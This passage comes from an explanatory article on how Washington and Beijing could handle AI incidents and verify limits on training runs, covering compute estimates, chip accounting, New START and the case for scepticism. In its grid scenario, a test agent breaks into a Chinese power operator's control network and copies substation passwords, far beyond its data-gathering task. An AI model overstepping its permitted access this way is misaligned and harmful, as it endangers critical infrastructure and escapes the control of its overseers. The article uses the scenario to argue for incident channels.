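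Each side also needs named officials who can be reached at any hour and have the authority to act. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's warning went unnoticed at first because it arrived in a public inbox. The U.S. government would have to decide whether to put its officials in the Treasury, which has led the talks, or in an agency that handles cyberattacks every day.

A deadline for governments achieves little unless companies have one too, because a government cannot pass on an incident that it never hears about. No federal law requires an American developer to report this kind of incident to Washington, and California's 15-day deadline would be far too slow for an intrusion that is still going on. The two governments could agree to notify each other within hours of discovery, send the details later, and require their developers to report at least as fast.

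The last requirement, a way to tell an accident from an attack, is the hardest to meet. According to The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it's unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

### An agent in the power grid

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased agent, and while looking for data on electricity prices, the agent gets into the control network of a grid operator in southern China. The operator's engineers can see that the intruder is using American servers, works faster than any person could and has copied the passwords for several substations, but an operation by American military hackers might look the same.

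The company may not know what its agent is doing, so Beijing would probably send the first message, asking whether the intruder is American. To answer, the desk in Washington would need the power to make every frontier developer search its records at once. The company responsible would stop the agent, and Washington would send Beijing the agent's original instructions, the time it started, the servers it used and every file and password it had taken.

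Chinese engineers could compare the American list of actions with their own records. If the list includes actions that Beijing hasn't mentioned, Washington probably has the real logs. That still doesn't prove the intrusion was an accident, because an intelligence agency could have written harmless-looking instructions as cover. Handing over the full list of stolen passwords is better evidence, because an innocent party would lose little by doing so, while an attacker would give up most of what the attack achieved.

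A warning is even more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese officials initially think there's a 70% chance that such an intrusion is deliberate, and that Washington would send an early warning in 60% of accidents but in only 5% of attacks, as a trick. If a warning comes, the chance of an attack falls to 0.7 × 0.05 ÷ (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 16%; otherwise it rises to about 85%.

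A working channel between the two governments also makes silence about an incident look more suspicious. If American developers often fail to notice what their agents do, as OpenAI did in Australia, Beijing may take an honest failure to report as a sign of guilt. Better monitoring inside the companies would make the channel safer to use.

A hotline can also go unanswered. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular contact may make such refusals less likely. The two militaries already review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). An AI channel could also hold meetings when nothing has gone wrong.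 Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, recommend something similar in the title of their article, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

### How large a forbidden training run would be

Both governments have an interest in making an incident channel work, at least when the incident is an accident. With a limit on training, however, a side that cheated might gain a decisive lead, so verification (checking that the other party is keeping the agreement) matters much more.

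Neither government has publicly proposed such a limit, and Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. It was written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt development. The draft is far stricter than current law in Europe or California, which only places duties on developers of larger models.

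The size of a forbidden training run affects how easily inspectors could detect it. The number of operations in a run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. The table also assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and cooling.

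| Size of run (operations) | H100s to finish in 90 days | Power | H100s to finish in a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | 80 | 0.1 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 MW | 79,000 | 110 MW |

A site that draws 450 megawatts is very hard to hide, but one that draws 0.45 megawatts could fit in an ordinary office building. So a limit near today's frontier is easier to verify than a stricter one, though it leaves more dangerous models legal.

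### What governments would declare and count

An agreement could start with each government declaring its data centres above a certain size, the serial numbers of the AI chips in each one, and every planned training run above a reporting threshold. Inspectors would then look for undeclared chips, buildings or electricity use.

Chips are the most promising thing to count because few factories can make the best ones. Inspectors who knew how many chips had left TSMC's factories could compare that number with the declarations. They would also need access to Chinese factories, or they would miss Huawei's chips.

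Chips already in use are a bigger problem. If inspectors accounted for 99% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, the missing 1% would be 160,000, enough for five simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 operations. China would also have to declare its smuggled chips, whose number outsiders can only roughly estimate. That would mean admitting to evasion of American law, so an amnesty might be needed to get an honest number.

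Power and buildings provide an independent check. Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of large data centres from satellite images and public permits, partly by counting cooling equipment. This works best for large, new sites where permits are public, and works badly for a few thousand chips inside an existing factory that already uses a lot of electricity.

### What the declared chips are doing

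Counting chips isn't enough to verify an agreement, because the same hardware can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed a way to check how the chips are used. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model and gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but it would no longer match if the developer changed the copy later. Inspectors then choose short stretches of the run at random, and the developer repeats them from the saved copies to test whether its record of the training is true.

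Inspectors could catch large-scale forgery with a modest number of random checks. If 1% of the stretches were forged, 300 checks would find at least one forgery about 95% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Identical calculations can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors need to allow for small differences without leaving enough room to cheat. The method also covers only the runs that a developer declares.

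To find undeclared runs on declared chips, inspectors would have to account for all of the chips' working time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The approaches deliberately overlap so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once.

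| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, permits and electricity records | Large undeclared data centres | In use; weak for small or disguised sites |
| Protected whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret projects | Familiar from other fields; hard to rely on in a state that punishes leaks |
| Counting chips from factory to data centre | Missing chips | Ordinary auditing, but there is no shared register |
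| Location checks on chips | Chips that have moved | Nvidia has built optional software; a state might defeat it |
| Repeating samples of a declared run | False training records | Shown in research; unproven at frontier scale |
| Devices that monitor traffic between chips | Undeclared training on declared chips | Needs development and testing |
| Chips that log or limit their own use | The same, with less access for inspectors | Needs new or modified hardware that resists tampering |

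Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology. Baker and colleagues also think verification is achievable, but warn that some of the tools have yet to be built or stress-tested. These findings are compatible because older methods might be good enough for a limit that only enormous training runs could break, while a strict or detailed agreement would need equipment that doesn't exist yet.

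None of these methods would verify the understanding about military decisions that Bessent described. An inspector can count missile launchers but can't tell by looking at one whether a person or a program will give the order to fire.

### A comparison with New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, had some of the same features. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. The two governments exchanged data on their weapons twice a year, gave every missile a unique identifier and notified each other when missiles moved. Each could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and each agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites. Although neither trusted the other, the two sides carried out more than 300 inspections in total.

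The declarations, serial numbers, surprise visits and satellites used to verify limits on missiles would also work for AI, but inspectors would have more to check. A missile has only one purpose, so finding one too many is enough to establish a violation, whereas chips have thousands of lawful uses, so an inspector must also find out what they have been used to compute. An AI agreement would also have to cover millions of chips, many of them owned by private companies and holding customers' data. New START covered several hundred deployed missiles and bombers on each side, all owned by the state.

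The comparison with nuclear weapons fits trained models even less well. A country that builds too many warheads can dismantle them while inspectors watch, but no inspector can be sure that a country has deleted every copy of a model. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to detect a forbidden training run before it finished.

China was never a party to New START, and it objects to joining the United States and Russia in nuclear negotiations because its arsenal is much smaller. It could make the same objection to a cap on the total number of AI chips, since a cap might lock in the American lead in computing power. A limit on the size of each training run would be easier for China to accept, because it would apply equally to both countries and affect the leading country first.

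New START also shows how fragile verification can be. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### The case for scepticism

One objection to verification is that a determined government could hide a training run by putting undeclared chips in a military base, where inspectors can't go, or by spreading the run over many small buildings. Developers have already trained small models across separate sites. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, on computers on three continents. That run took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26, and the method may get harder as models grow.

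An agreement can work even if inspectors don't find every hidden chip, as long as they would probably discover a forbidden run before it finished. Smaller clusters are easier to hide but take longer, which gives inspectors and informants more time. A site with 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, and the government would have to keep engineers, suppliers and electricity workers quiet the whole time. This approach works well for large runs but poorly if the limit is 10^24 operations.

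Efficiency gains are a more serious threat to a limit on computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a training run that takes 32,000 chips today would take 4,000 in two years. Governments could lower the limit as methods improve, but each reduction would make violations harder to detect. A limit might therefore gain governments some years but not solve the problem permanently. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient methods, but inspectors would find this research much harder to monitor than data centres.

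Companies and governments also fear that inspections would expose secrets. American developers already complain that Chinese companies copy their models through distillation, and they would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into their data centres. Cryptographic fingerprints would help, as would a machine in a sealed room that repeats part of a training run and reports only whether the results match. But both sides would have to trust the machine. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. China would not readily rely on American chips for verification, and the United States would have the same doubts about Chinese ones. Engineers from the two countries could build the equipment together and take apart randomly chosen units to check them, but the hardware would need years of testing by people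 trying to defeat it before it could be used.

States use inspectors because they don't trust each other, so mistrust doesn't make an agreement pointless, but it does raise the standard of proof. If Washington believes that the winner of the AI race will take everything, even a 5% chance of undetected cheating may be too high, and Beijing can reason in the same way. A less ambitious agreement would put less at stake. The two governments could first notify each other of their largest training runs and compare how they test for dangerous capabilities, as Bessent proposed. False notifications would do limited harm, and inspectors could test their methods before anyone's security depended on them.
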